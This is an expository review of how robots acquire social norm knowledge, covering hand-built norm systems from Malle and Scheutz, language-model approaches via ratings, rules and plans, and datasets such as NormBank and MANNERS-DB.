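# Large language models as sources of social norm knowledge for robots

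## Social norms and the hand-built norm systems of earlier robots

Robots that work among people have to meet expectations that nobody spells out when giving an order. If someone in a shared flat asks a household robot for a cup of coffee, the robot could take a clean mug from the cupboard, or it could pick up the mug a flatmate put down a minute ago, tip out the tea and fill that one. Both fulfil the request, but most people would accept only the clean mug. A robot that takes the flatmate's mug has broken a social norm, which is an expectation, shared in a community, about what one should, may or should not do in a given situation.

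Until about 2023, researchers who wanted robots to respect such norms mostly wrote them by hand or collected them in surveys. They stored them as an explicit norm system, a set of norms that people can read and edit and that a program can reason over. Many researchers have since turned to language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text. The older work still supplies most of the field's vocabulary, and its difficulties explain why language models looked attractive.

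### What counts as a norm

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls a rule a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and which situations it covers, and prefer to follow it on the condition that they expect enough others to follow it and believe enough others think they ought to. If either expectation is missing, they no longer prefer to follow the rule. For example, an employee who expects the firm to pay by seniority won't ask for a salary to match her degree. Bicchieri rejects theories that equate norms with regular behavior, because people also share habits such as brushing their teeth in the morning, which they do whether or not they expect others to.

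What people expect of others can differ greatly from what they privately think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a survey in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Anyone who collects norms for a robot has to decide whether to ask people about their own views or about what they expect of others.

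Roboticists have used a simpler definition. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. The demand separates norms from popular preferences. People insist that others stand in line for coffee, for example, but not that others put milk in it. The definition omits Bicchieri's conditional preference, which is convenient for engineers because a robot can store the facts that people queue and demand queuing of one another without anyone having to decide what the robot itself prefers.

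Norms come in at least three types. A prescription is a norm to do something, a prohibition is a norm not to, and a permission leaves the action open. Malle and colleagues give each type a different role in the planner, the part of a robot that turns a goal into a sequence of actions. A prescription creates a goal, a prohibition stops the robot from pursuing a goal if any step or consequence is prohibited, and a permission confirms a goal the robot already has. Prohibitions are harder to handle because they are endless in number, they don't specify what to do instead, and newcomers have nothing to observe when everyone obeys them. Bicchieri notes that people who move abroad learn rules like not staring at passers-by only through trial and error.

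### The program of Malle and Scheutz

Much of this thinking comes from a collaboration between Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, who directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts. In 2014 they and Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute started a project with Scheutz as principal investigator. In an interview published by Brown University (2014), Malle said that people usually take moral competence to mean doing the right thing, and that this leaves out several other capacities.

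Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, divide moral competence into four parts:

1. a system of norms, with the language and concepts to communicate about them;
2. moral cognition and affect, which in people serve to detect violations and judge who is to blame;
3. moral decision making and action;
4. moral communication, such as criticizing, explaining and apologizing.

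A robot with all four parts of moral competence would have a norm against taking a flatmate's tea, would notice when a visitor took it, would leave the mug alone when fetching coffee, and would apologize if it had tipped the tea out by mistake. A later version, *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015), counts five parts because it lists moral vocabulary separately. It also allows for partial competence. For instance, if a robot classified violations reasonably well, people might trust it as a security monitor long before they trusted it to decide anything. But all the other parts depend on the norm system, so designers have to build that first.

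### What a norm representation needs

Malle and colleagues (2019) describe six properties of human norms that a robot's stored norms would have to share. Each stored norm has to indicate its type and be tied to a context. When they asked people for the prescriptions that hold in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the answers were specific to a single scene. The robot also needs to estimate each norm's prevalence, meaning how many people in the community comply with it.

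The fifth property is deontic force, the strength of the duty a norm imposes. English has terms for degrees of force, from "suggested" up to "required" and from "frowned upon" up to "forbidden", and people largely agree on their order. Force matters most where norms conflict. If every available action breaks some norm, the robot should break the weakest. The sixth property is organization. The norms that people list for a scene seem to form a network, with a few widely shared ones at the core and weaker ones around the edge.

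Activation by context is the hardest of these to engineer. People lower their voices when they see a library, but nobody knows exactly how the sight triggers the norm. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, explored two models of the process. As the 2019 paper describes them, a robot might gather features of a scene until it can classify the scene as a library, and then activate all the library norms at once. Or single features, such as a chair, someone else's phone or a person giving a speech, could each trigger norms without the robot classifying the scene as a whole. Both models demand a lot of perception, since a context depends on how people, roles, actions and places are related as well as on which objects are present. In 2019 Malle and colleagues thought robots could not yet recognize such relations. That judgment is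 outdated, since it predates the models that interpret camera images for robots today.

### One norm in logical form

The simplest notation for a norm with its context is a conditional, C → D(A). C is the context condition, A is the action, and D is a deontic operator that marks the action as prescribed, prohibited or permitted. A norm for a nurse's assistant robot, from Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, looks like this:

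in a patient's room → D(be quiet)

with D here meaning "prescribed". A norm in this form, stated together with the setting and circumstances in which it holds, is a situational norm.

The arrow causes trouble because, in classical logic, adding a condition never cancels a conclusion. If being in a patient's room is enough to require quiet, then so is being there while the patient asks a question. But the robot should also learn that a question calls for an answer, and with the plain arrow it then has both a duty to speak and a duty not to. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that the arrow suits norms poorly, and suggest writing D(A, C) instead, a relation between an action and a context, whose value runs from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed).

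The 2020 paper extends this to a tuple, N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩, which adds the community S, the force f and the prevalence P, and changes the scale to run from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest prescription. Suppose that keeping quiet in a patient's room has a force of 0.5 and answering a patient has a force of 0.8. The robot would receive a penalty of 0.5 for answering and 0.8 for staying silent, so it answers. Malle and colleagues also treat efficiency as a norm, with a force of perhaps 0.3, so that a robot in a hurry would still be polite. Their robot receives penalties for violating norms but no rewards for following them, because otherwise it would constantly collect rewards for all the prohibitions it wasn't breaking.

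Ribino and Lodato, in *ERCIM News*, describe a small working system in which a robot changes its plan to follow social norms. The robot has to collect a packet from a post office while following three norms: greet people you meet, say sorry if you bump into someone, and give up your seat to the elderly. When it bumps into somebody on the way, it adds an apology to its plan. At the post office it sits down on a free chair, and when an elderly customer comes in, it changes its plan again and gives up the seat. The system works as intended, but it covers only the situations the three norms describe.

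### Collecting norms from people

Researchers have to identify norms before they can store them. In the first of two studies, Malle and colleagues showed 80 online participants pictures of everyday scenes. Each participant saw four of eight scenes, which included a library, a beach and a restaurant, and had up to sixty seconds per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" or, in the other condition, "not allowed to do here". Two assistants merged different wordings of the same norm, and the researchers kept the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions for each scene. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. Participants also came up with fewer prohibitions than prescriptions.

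In the other study, people recognized norms instead of producing them. A hundred participants saw a scene together with fourteen actions, seven from that scene's own list and seven from the lists of other scenes, and pressed a key to show whether each norm applied. They quickly and almost unanimously accepted the scene's own prescriptions, but they also accepted about half of the prescriptions from other scenes. Malle and colleagues conclude that norms were highly specific to context in both studies, but the recognition results support that less well than the typed lists do. People who list norms for a scene evidently leave out many that they would endorse if asked, and a robot whose norms came from the lists would lack them.

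The researchers planned to use the lists to fill a "Starting Norm Base", in effect a large table of contexts, actions and deontic forces. When the robot recognizes a context, it loads that context's norms and treats every action without an entry as irrelevant. For a hospital robot, the designers would also consult training materials and manuals, and interview the people involved.

The next step is a Norm-Learning Game. A human teacher from the community describes a situation in text, the robot proposes a plan, and the teacher corrects it if the robot has mistaken the context, lacks a norm, or has given a norm the wrong force. The robot doesn't carry out its plans, so it can learn prohibitions by proposing actions that would be offensive or dangerous on a real ward. As of 2020, the researchers had not fully tested the method.

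### Why coverage became the bottleneck

The design is sensible, but it requires too many entries to work. Malle and colleagues planned to start with a dozen or so broad contexts, such as a hallway, a break room and a patient's room, and then distinguish variants, such as whether the patient is alone, with a doctor or with a visitor. A dozen rooms and three yes-or-no features (is anyone asleep, is there a visitor, is somebody on the phone) already make 96 contexts, and a home has far more than three features that matter. Malle and Scheutz say in *Learning How to Behave* (2019) that programming the whole network of human norms in advance is "impossible".

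The methods then available for teaching robots norms also had gaps. Malle and his co-authors give the example of an ice-cream stand at the beach in summer. Queuing there and eating the ice cream afterwards are both common, but only queuing reflects a norm, and a robot that only counts how often people do each cannot tell the difference. Learning from reward and punishment requires the robot to commit violations, or at least witness them, and few people would want a robot to experiment on them in this way. Malle and his co-authors therefore recommended a "hybrid", in which designers supply a starting set of norms and the robot revises it through instruction, observation and the disapproval of the people around it. This approach still required people to write the starting set and teach the robot.

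Giving robots social norms still takes human labor. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, a thesis in the explicit tradition, complains that artificial agents still cause annoyance and harm unless people give them a great deal of explicit guidance. One example is a voice assistant that doesn't understand why it shouldn't announce the weather to someone who is asleep. *EvoPlan* (2026), which presents a method for extracting unstated norms from a robot's past operation logs, says that the usual alternatives each need a hand-written specification, examples of violations labeled by people, or pairs of behaviors ranked by people.

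### Language models, vision-language models and planners

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train it to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text, adjusting the values slightly after each prediction to make the right word more likely. Further training, on example instructions and on ratings of its answers, turns this predictor into a system that answers questions. The text includes novels, advice columns, house rules and complaints about flatmates, so a network that can predict how such passages continue has picked up a good deal about social norms, such as whose mug one may take, without anyone having to enter them in a table.

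A vision-language model accepts images or video as well as text, so it can answer questions about what a camera shows. In many recent robots, a model of either kind also serves as the planner. It receives the instruction, often a camera image, and perhaps a list of actions the robot can carry out, then returns a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen, opening the cupboard and taking a mug. Other software turns the steps into movement. Google's PaLM-E and RT-2, both from 2023, were early systems that linked such models to robots, and *NormAct* (2026) describes turning images and instructions into plans as an increasingly common use of these models.

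Large language models appeal to people who have tried to fill in a norm table. A developer can describe a situation that no survey covered, such as a flatmate leaving a cup of tea half-finished, and get an answer in seconds. Designers of explicit norm systems object to relying on such answers, and a fluent answer can still be wrong about what the people in the room expect.

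## Three ways a language model can supply a norm to a robot

Suppose someone tells a household robot to vacuum the living room, and the robot arrives to find a flatmate asleep on the sofa. It has no stored norm for this case, so its software sends a description of the scene to a language model. The designer can have the software ask for any of three things:

- an appropriateness rating, which is a number for how acceptable a proposed action is in the situation (vacuuming now might get 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5);
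- a rule in words, such as "Don't use loud appliances in a room where someone is asleep";
- a plan, such as going to the kitchen, vacuuming there and checking the living room again in an hour, which respects the norm without stating it.

Any of these three methods would let the flatmate sleep. The choice of method matters more when the model is wrong, because it determines what the designer can inspect and correct.

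### Ratings

Much of the research on ratings relies on scores that people gave to simulated scenes. Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020), in *Mind Your Manners!*, generated pictures of a robot in a home in different social settings and asked people how appropriate various household actions would be. Zhang and Soh (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, turned these scenes into text and asked language models the same question, with five answers to choose from. A version of GPT-3.5 with no training on the human scores matched them about as closely as a network trained on them. It agreed with the majority of people in 96% of scenes when the action was carrying small objects, but in only 56% when it was vacuuming. Many of the errors were about space. According to one answer, the nearest person was 0.53 meters from the robot, so a working area of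 two meters would not intrude on them.

*GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024) built on this method and added human explanations. Its system, also called GRACE, first gives the model a text description of the scene and one action, then reads the probability of each of the five answers. The score is the average of the values 1 to 5, weighted by those probabilities. If the model assigns 0.5 to "very inappropriate", 0.3 to "inappropriate", and 0.1 each to "neutral" and "appropriate", the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.8.

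Next, a classifier predicts whether people would agree with one another about the scene. If they probably would, GRACE outputs the model's score unchanged. If not, it also uses a person's explanation, such as that a child is next to the robot. The researchers sorted explanations into seven categories, including safety, crowding and whether people are busy, and gave each category three possible values (for instance, busy, available or neutral).

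The scores and the explanation then go into an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and builds its output from that list. The input consists of scores for nine household actions, the seven explanation values, and a switch. With the switch in one position, the network receives the language model's scores and learns how the explanation should shift them to match the scores people gave. In the other position, it receives people's scores with a blank explanation and learns to fill in the explanation.

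On 3,000 simulated scenes, GPT-4o alone predicted the human scores with a root mean square error (which counts large errors more heavily) of 1.37 points and a correlation of 0.34. GRACE reduced the error to 1.10 and raised the correlation to 0.52. A network trained on scene features, without a language model, had an error of 1.21 and a correlation of 0.42.

This gain evidently came mostly from the human scores and explanations rather than the language model. On its own, the small model Llama 8B did much worse than GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.15, but after correction with explanations the two reached 0.55 and 0.57. The annotators also wrote their explanations to justify their own scores, so an explanation reveals part of the answer. The classifier that determines when to use an explanation was barely better than chance on these scenes. Doğan and colleagues had not yet tried GRACE on a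 robot.

In one of their test scenes, which is similar to the sleeping flatmate example, a person is lying on a sofa. People gave vacuuming a 2 but mopping a 5. Given these human scores, GRACE generated the explanation that people were not available, which doesn't account for the difference. The reason is probably that vacuum cleaners are loud, but the network couldn't output this because the researchers had dropped the noise category when too few explanations mentioned it.

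A designer who uses ratings can compare each number with human opinion and set a threshold below which the robot won't act. But if the model gives a 4 to vacuuming while the flatmate sleeps, the designer can't tell from the number whether the model overlooked the sleeper or underestimated the noise. The designer can raise the threshold or retrain on more human scores, but either change will also affect the robot's behavior in other situations. Ratings also don't separate permission from obligation, as explicit norm systems do. A 5 for offering a guest a drink could mean that the robot may offer one or that it must.

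Researchers continue to use ratings. In *Mind the Context*, Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026) extended the scenes from homes to offices, where starting a conversation in a crowded room may interrupt a meeting. They showed pictures of the scenes to three vision-language models. The best model reached a correlation of 0.22 with human scores, compared with 0.55 for a network trained on human scores. All three models were very small, so the result is weak evidence about leading models. *RobotEQ-Video* (2026) reduces the scale to two values by prompting a model to give, for each action on a list, a brief reason and a label of "should do" or "should not do".

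### Rules

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write tidying rules from a handful of examples. A user might say that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while black and dark purple shirts go in the closet. The model receives these examples as lines of code and completes a comment with the general rule that light-colored clothes go in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet. In a second request, the model receives only this rule and a list of new objects, such as navy socks and a beige shirt, and assigns each a place. The robot's image classifier also takes its categories from the rule, so it only has to tell light clothes from dark ones. With these categories, it classified 95.5% of the objects correctly, compared with 52.3% when it had to choose among the names of all the objects in the tests.

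In 96 text scenarios, the method put 91.2% of new objects in the right place, compared with 78.5% when the model worked directly from the examples without writing a rule. Writing a rule therefore improved the model's own decisions, as well as producing something people could read. With no examples, the model got only 45.6% right, because common sense couldn't tell it where a particular person keeps their socks. With rules written by a human, it got 97.5% right. A real robot put away 85% of objects correctly.

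TidyBot learns one person's preferences rather than norms, since people don't demand that others keep their socks in a drawer. The same method could produce norms, but it would carry over the same errors. Wu and colleagues found that the most common error was an overly specific rule, which listed only the objects in the examples and so didn't cover new ones. Other rules were too general. The model sometimes merged a top drawer and a bottom drawer into "drawers", so the rule didn't specify which drawer to use.

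A robot that learned about sleeping people from one afternoon could likewise learn a rule that is too narrow or too broad. "Don't vacuum when Anna is asleep on the sofa" wouldn't cover a guest dozing in an armchair, while "don't clean when someone is in the living room" would stop the robot from dusting quietly. A designer can spot either mistake by reading the rule and fix it by changing a few words, without retraining. But reading the rule doesn't show whether the robot can apply it. The robot must still detect a sleeping person with its camera, and the model must classify a vacuum cleaner as loud.

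*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a newer system that questions the user instead of relying on examples of their choices. A language model looks through sample requests for preferences it hasn't yet learned, asks the user about them, and writes a numbered list of rules. If its decisions get worse, the system can ask again and revise the list, but it keeps the new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on decisions it made using the old ones. On three datasets, CLIPR chose the preferred action in 83%, 48% and 67% of cases, compared with 75%, 36% and 31% for TidyBot's method. Rules written by one language model also worked with others, so a designer could replace the model and keep the rules.

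An excerpt from their user study shows why someone should still read the list. When the system asked about drinks with a meal, the user always wanted them cold and wanted no caffeine after 2 pm. The resulting rules were to always serve drinks cold, and to avoid caffeine after lunch but allow it in the morning. The first rule no longer mentions the meal, so the robot may well serve this user iced coffee at breakfast. The user can at least see why from the list and correct the rule.

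### Plans

The software prompts a model to plan the robot's actions. *TaskGround* (2026) describes the task as turning a complete household scene and a request in everyday language into a sequence of actions at the level of the robot's skills. In many systems, the model generates one command at a time and receives the result before generating the next.

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated household with 750 scored episodes to test such planners. At each turn the model can get a panoramic view from the robot, the time, the current room, what the robot is holding, what it has heard, and whether its last command worked. The model can search a room, move, pick things up, hand them over or speak. In one episode it responds to a hint from a resident, Arthur, that he needs his umbrella, although none of its commands includes a norm about responding to hints. It checks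 its memory, recovers from a failed search and from trying to pick up the umbrella when it is out of reach, and then hands it to him.

Researchers have used similar methods on physical robots. In *SocialCoAct* (2026), a vision-language model turns a humanoid robot's view and the conversation so far into speech and matching gestures or movements. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a model chooses a robot's next action based on how people near it behave. An expert accepted 14 of the 17 decisions based on people's distance from the robot. When the model was too uncertain, the robot made a move to see how the person would react. The expert approved of fewer than half of these moves.

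Of the three, plans give a designer the least to inspect. If the model sends the robot to vacuum the kitchen, it may have done so because the flatmate is asleep on the sofa or because the kitchen looked dirtier. The designer can run the same scene with the sofa empty, and if the plan stays the same, the sleeping flatmate probably didn't affect it. Asking the model for its reasons is quicker but less reliable, because the explanation it generates may not match what produced the plan.

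The easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt. One part of Kim and colleagues' benchmark gives models explicit norms for a family celebrating the Korean Lunar New Year and tests whether they follow them. *RobotValues* (2026), which has models choose among household actions that favor different human values, shows that such instructions can fail. The models had trouble working out which action served the value they were supposed to put first, and trouble choosing an action that differed from their default preference. A value such as privacy leaves the model to work out what to do, so the designer should probably write a specific rule, such as "don't vacuum near sleeping people" rather than "be considerate". Such a rule makes the norm explicit, and some systems go further and give the planner a whole written constitution.

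### The case for replacing hand-written norms

The argument for moving norms out of hand-written code comes partly from research on normative multi-agent systems, which are groups of independent programs, or agents, that follow norms. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield, 2024) argues that the field's usual method has failed to scale. Programmers write norms in logic before the agent starts work, but norms change, many are too nuanced to formalize, and the resulting systems fail outside the small domains they were built for. People also discuss norms in ordinary language, which a language model can process directly. The paper proposes that language models take over three jobs: discovering a society's norms, reasoning about which apply and whether someone has broken them, and choosing actions that conform.

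Their example is an imagined childcare robot called Rosie. A child under three asks Rosie for a large pair of scissors to cut paper. Rosie already stores some general norms, and it queries a language model trained on childcare to check whether fetching the scissors would violate any. The model identifies two violations, so Rosie requests an alternative, and the model suggests getting the mother's consent and then bringing safety scissors. Rosie stores the new, more specific norms so that it doesn't have to query the model next time. Rosie therefore uses a judgment, a plan and written rules together. It still has an explicit norm system, but the language model replaces the labor of adding norms to it.

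Savarimuthu and colleagues also listed obstacles, including invented facts, the cost of training, the scarcity of data on particular cultures, and the difficulty of turning a model's text into actions. They expected most of the problems with the models themselves to ease soon.

The same researchers, with Shawn He of Massey University, tested whether language models can detect norm violations, one of the abilities Rosie would need. For *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024), they generated 80 stories about a family of four, each a list of 6 to 30 events such as "Peter entered the study". They gave three models ten household norms, for example that nobody should enter an occupied bathroom, and asked whether each story violated each norm. Three people also judged every story, and the researchers treated the majority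 verdict as correct. GPT-4 agreed with that verdict 86% of the time, Mixtral 81% and Llama 2 58%.

These figures make the models look better than they are. GPT-4 missed 51% of the violations that people found and raised a false alarm in 4% of the other cases. Those rates and its overall accuracy imply that only about a fifth of the cases were violations, so a program that always answered "no violation" would have scored about 79%. Some of GPT-4's misses may have been abstentions, since the researchers counted "cannot be determined" as a no. Even so, a robot that overlooks half of all violations isn't much use for judging whether its own next action would be a violation. All three models are now long out of date, but Kim and colleagues found that current models still tend to do worse when they have to fulfill a request within household rules.

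The models in the pilot did better on prohibitions than on obligations, averaging 82% and 68% respectively. He and colleagues suggest that training texts contain more prohibitions. It may also be harder to notice that someone failed to do something. The models did worst on a norm that fruit and vegetables other than bananas belong in the refrigerator, perhaps because it conflicts with common sense about which vegetables to refrigerate.

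The researchers also had to rewrite their prompt several times to state who was the husband and who was the wife, that everybody started in the living room, that nobody else was in the house, and that anything the story didn't mention hadn't happened. A designer who relies on a language model for norms doesn't have to write them, but may still have to describe the household in detail.

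## Datasets that tie norms to situations

A robot needs those household details because one extra fact can reverse a norm. A robot should normally stay out of an occupied bathroom, but it should go in if the person inside has fallen and is calling for help. This reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion.

A robot that learns a norm without its situation may do too much or too little. One that has learned "clear away used cups" will take a flatmate's half-finished tea, while one that has learned "leave other people's cups alone" will never tidy up after a party. Storing a separate norm for each circumstance doesn't solve the problem. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *NORMBANK* that it is usually fine to drink soda while working, and fine for a waiter to drink soda, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. The robot can't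 work out the norm for the combination from the norms for its parts, so it needs another source for it.

### Rules of thumb from online dilemmas

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) contains 292,000 "rules of thumb", such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5 am. Crowd workers read 104,000 one-sentence situations and wrote one to five rules that each situation brought to mind. Most of the situations were titles of posts on two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly. The others came from the Dear Abby advice column and a collection of short everyday stories.

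Each rule had to make sense without the situation that inspired it. For "Not tipping my cashier last Tuesday", a rule that mentions last Tuesday is unacceptable under the guidelines, but one that says it's usually OK not to tip cashiers in shops is acceptable. A rule therefore includes only the circumstances its writer thought worth mentioning, and often it includes none. The rules about smoking include "You should not smoke inside" and "It's bad to smoke". A robot in a hotel couldn't learn from either rule that smoking is allowed in the smoking lounge.

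The workers also guessed how many people would agree with each rule, from under 1% to over 90%, and rated how much cultural pressure they felt for or against the action on a five-step scale. These labels roughly supply the prevalence and deontic force that an explicit norm system needs, and a robot could use the pressure label to choose between conflicting rules. But the workers rated each action as worded in the rule, so the label doesn't change with the circumstances.

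The dataset is broad, and its rules are in ordinary language that a model can learn from. But it mostly covers quarrels with friends, partners and relatives, and *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) argues that it lacks the physical detail a robot needs to tell which object a speaker means.

### How NormBank records a situation

Ziems and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They started with a behavior and asked people in which circumstances it would be expected, okay or unexpected. Their taxonomy of circumstances, called SCENE, borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to actors playing roles before an audience. It has five parts:

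- the setting, which is one of 129 places, such as a bus, a classroom or an elevator;
- the environment, such as the noise, the weather, the time of day or the country;
- the roles of the people present, such as customer or barista;
- their attributes, such as age, religion, diet or being dizzy;
- their behaviors, including whatever else they are doing at the time.

NormBank contains about 155,000 norms built from 63,000 different constraints, with an average of 2.6 per norm. A constraint is a single condition, such as "PERSON's role is 'barista'".

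The researchers used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, to generate the roles and behaviors. To get roles, they gave it openings such as "Some roles at a casino:" to continue. They also prompted it for unexpected behaviors, because otherwise it would have listed mostly typical ones. After cleaning, about 113 behaviors per setting remained.

Crowd workers in the United States wrote the norms. Each worker received a setting and a behavior, picked constraints from menus or typed new ones, and joined them with "and" and "or". For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected if the person is the dentist or a patient who is checking in. The workers had to pass a test and complete a trial round with written feedback, and the researchers later audited three random samples.

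The label "expected" covers both behavior that duty requires and behavior that is merely very likely, while "unexpected" covers both forbidden behavior and behavior that is merely very unlikely. One entry labels growing tomatoes in a garden "unexpected" when the temperature is freezing and the gardener isn't using a greenhouse, although doing so breaks no norm. Malle and colleagues' ice-cream stand raised the same problem of separating what is common from what people demand. Ziems and colleagues chose these labels to describe what people do without passing moral judgment, and they warn against using NormBank for advice. A robot that read "unexpected" as "prohibited" would learn many prohibitions that nobody holds. It also couldn't tell a serious violation from a trivial one, because the labels don't include deontic force.

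### Changing one constraint at a time

One NormBank entry says that smoking a cigar in a limousine is okay when four constraints all hold:

1. the smoker is an adult;
2. the other person is older than a grade-school child;
3. the other person isn't bothered by smoke;
4. the limousine's rules don't forbid smoking.

Suppose a robot attendant in the limousine has to decide whether to offer a passenger a light. It shouldn't if the passenger is fifteen. If the passenger is an adult, it still shouldn't if a six-year-old is sitting opposite, even if the child doesn't mind the smoke, if the person opposite is an adult with asthma, or if there is a no-smoking sign on the door. Any one of these conditions is enough to overturn the "okay".

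The entry covers only the case in which all four constraints hold. To conclude that smoking is unacceptable when any of them fails, the robot needs further entries or a model that has learned from them. It also has to find out which constraints hold. A camera can help it estimate ages and read the sign, but the robot would probably have to ask whether the smoke bothers anyone. *ClarifyDelphi* (2022) describes a way to generate such questions, aiming for those whose answers would most affect the judgment.

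The list of constraints is also incomplete. If the limousine stops at a gas pump, all four constraints still hold, but nobody should light a cigar. A fifth constraint could cover this case, but there will always be another exception. Ziems and colleagues accept that some situations can't reasonably be expressed as a set of constraints.

Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, consider NormBank's fixed categories too rigid. They took 115,000 actions from Social Chemistry 101 and had language models write free-text contexts that make each action more or less acceptable, with a reason for each context. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable in a field of dry grass, because the fire could get out of control. The resulting dataset, Delta-Rules-of-Thumb, has 578,000 contexts. Free text can describe circumstances that fixed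 categories leave out, but it is harder for a program to check against a robot's sensor data.

### How reliable NormBank's norms are

Ziems and colleagues had other people evaluate a sample of NormBank's entries. The evaluators judged about 82% of the constraints relevant, but thought only 55% of the situations fit their label. Ziems and colleagues attribute this to differences in background. For example, one annotator who knew of a Cambodian New Year tradition of honoring ancestors marked it as normal, while another who didn't know of it marked it as unexpected. Such differences surely explain some of the disagreement, but a robot that looked up a single entry would still often follow a norm that other people reject.

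The evaluators also judged constraints written by language models. They accepted 61% of the situations from a later version of GPT-3, which had seen only seven examples. This was a higher rate than for the entries people had written. Ziems and colleagues found that GPT-3's norms tended to be more typical. Typical norms are easier to agree with, but they are less useful in a dataset meant to cover unusual situations.

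To test whether a model can learn from NormBank, the researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to predict an entry's label from its setting, behavior and constraints. It got 75% right on combinations of setting and behavior that it hadn't seen. They then trained this model further on four other tasks and compared it with a RoBERTa that hadn't been trained on NormBank. The table also shows results for a RoBERTa trained first on Social IQa, a set of questions about people's motives and feelings, instead of NormBank.

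| Task | No extra training | Social IQa first | NormBank first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging moral anecdotes | 68.3% | 68.0% | 68.7% |
| Choosing between two actions in a dilemma | 64.3% | 70.9% | 71.1% |
| Social IQa | 59.9% | – | 64.2% |
| Cause and effect in everyday stories | 59.8% | 63.5% | 61.2% |

Training on NormBank improved results on every task. The largest gain was on dilemmas, but training on Social IQa helped almost as much there, so the gain may come from extra training on text about social life rather than from NormBank's constraints. None of the tasks involved choosing an action for a robot. A planner could also look up NormBank entries as it runs, without further training.

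### Ratings of household scenes

Social Chemistry 101 and NormBank cover people's behavior, whereas MANNERS-DB, by Tjomsland and colleagues, contains judgments about a robot's actions. Their software generated 1,000 pictures of the same living room, randomly varying how many people, children and pets were present, where they stood, which way they faced and whether music was playing. For each scene, fifteen people rated 16 robot actions from 1 to 5. Half of the actions took place within a circle around the robot, and most of the others were the same actions carried out in the direction of an arrow.

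The scores show how norms depend on space, which the other two datasets barely cover. People rated most actions as more appropriate when the robot was farther from people, especially vacuuming, mopping and carrying furniture. The exception was starting a conversation, which they rated most appropriate when the robot was very close and when it and the nearest person faced each other. The preference for closeness surprised the researchers. A robot can measure distances and directions with its own sensors, so it could apply these findings fairly directly.

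How much the scene mattered depended on the action. For vacuuming within the circle, differences between scenes accounted for about 32% of the variation in individual scores, compared with about 5% for carrying drinks. Tjomsland and colleagues describe the agreement between annotators as high, but for carrying drinks, two people looking at the same scene hardly agreed more than two people looking at different scenes. When the scene makes little difference, a model can do well by giving the same answer every time, which may be why GPT-3.5 did much better on carrying small objects than on vacuuming in Zhang and Soh's test.

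Researchers often average the scores, as Karpinski and colleagues did for their home and office scenes. An average of 3 could mean that everyone was neutral, or that half gave a 1 and half a 5. Other work preserves the disagreement. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023) presents 2,000 situations shown in pictures, each with judgments from five people, and splits them into two sets by how much the five people agreed. *StARS* (2026) uses scores from an extended version of MANNERS-DB to model what different people consider appropriate.

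A robot can't learn reversals like the one with the waiter from MANNERS-DB. The 29 numbers that describe each scene include the distance to the nearest child, but not the time of day, who lives there or whose cup is on the table. A robot trained only on these scores would learn to keep its distance when vacuuming, but not to avoid vacuuming at 5 am.

### Testing models on norms that models wrote

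When language models help write the situations and norms used to test language models, a high score may show only that the models agree with one another. MANNERS-DB avoids this problem because a program placed the figures at random and people supplied the ratings. People also wrote the rules in Social Chemistry 101, but it has been public since 2020, so newer models may well have trained on it.

Several other datasets rely on software for part of their content. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on video, *RobotEQ* (2026) tests them on images, and SNIC (Abrams and colleagues) uses short descriptions of scenes. The table shows how people checked each dataset.

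| Dataset | What software wrote | What people did | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormBank | GPT-3 proposed roles and behaviors | Wrote the constraints for each label | Behaviors that GPT-3 didn't propose are missing |
| Delta-Rules-of-Thumb | Models wrote contexts and reasons | Rated examples to train a filter, then checked 1,000 entries | About 14% of the contexts in that check were invalid |
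| EgoNormia | Models proposed answers and filtered questions | Two people checked each answer, and the researchers settled disagreements | Models decided which questions people saw |
| RobotEQ | AI generated the images | Checked the images and labeled the behaviors | Social cues may be easier to see than in a real home |
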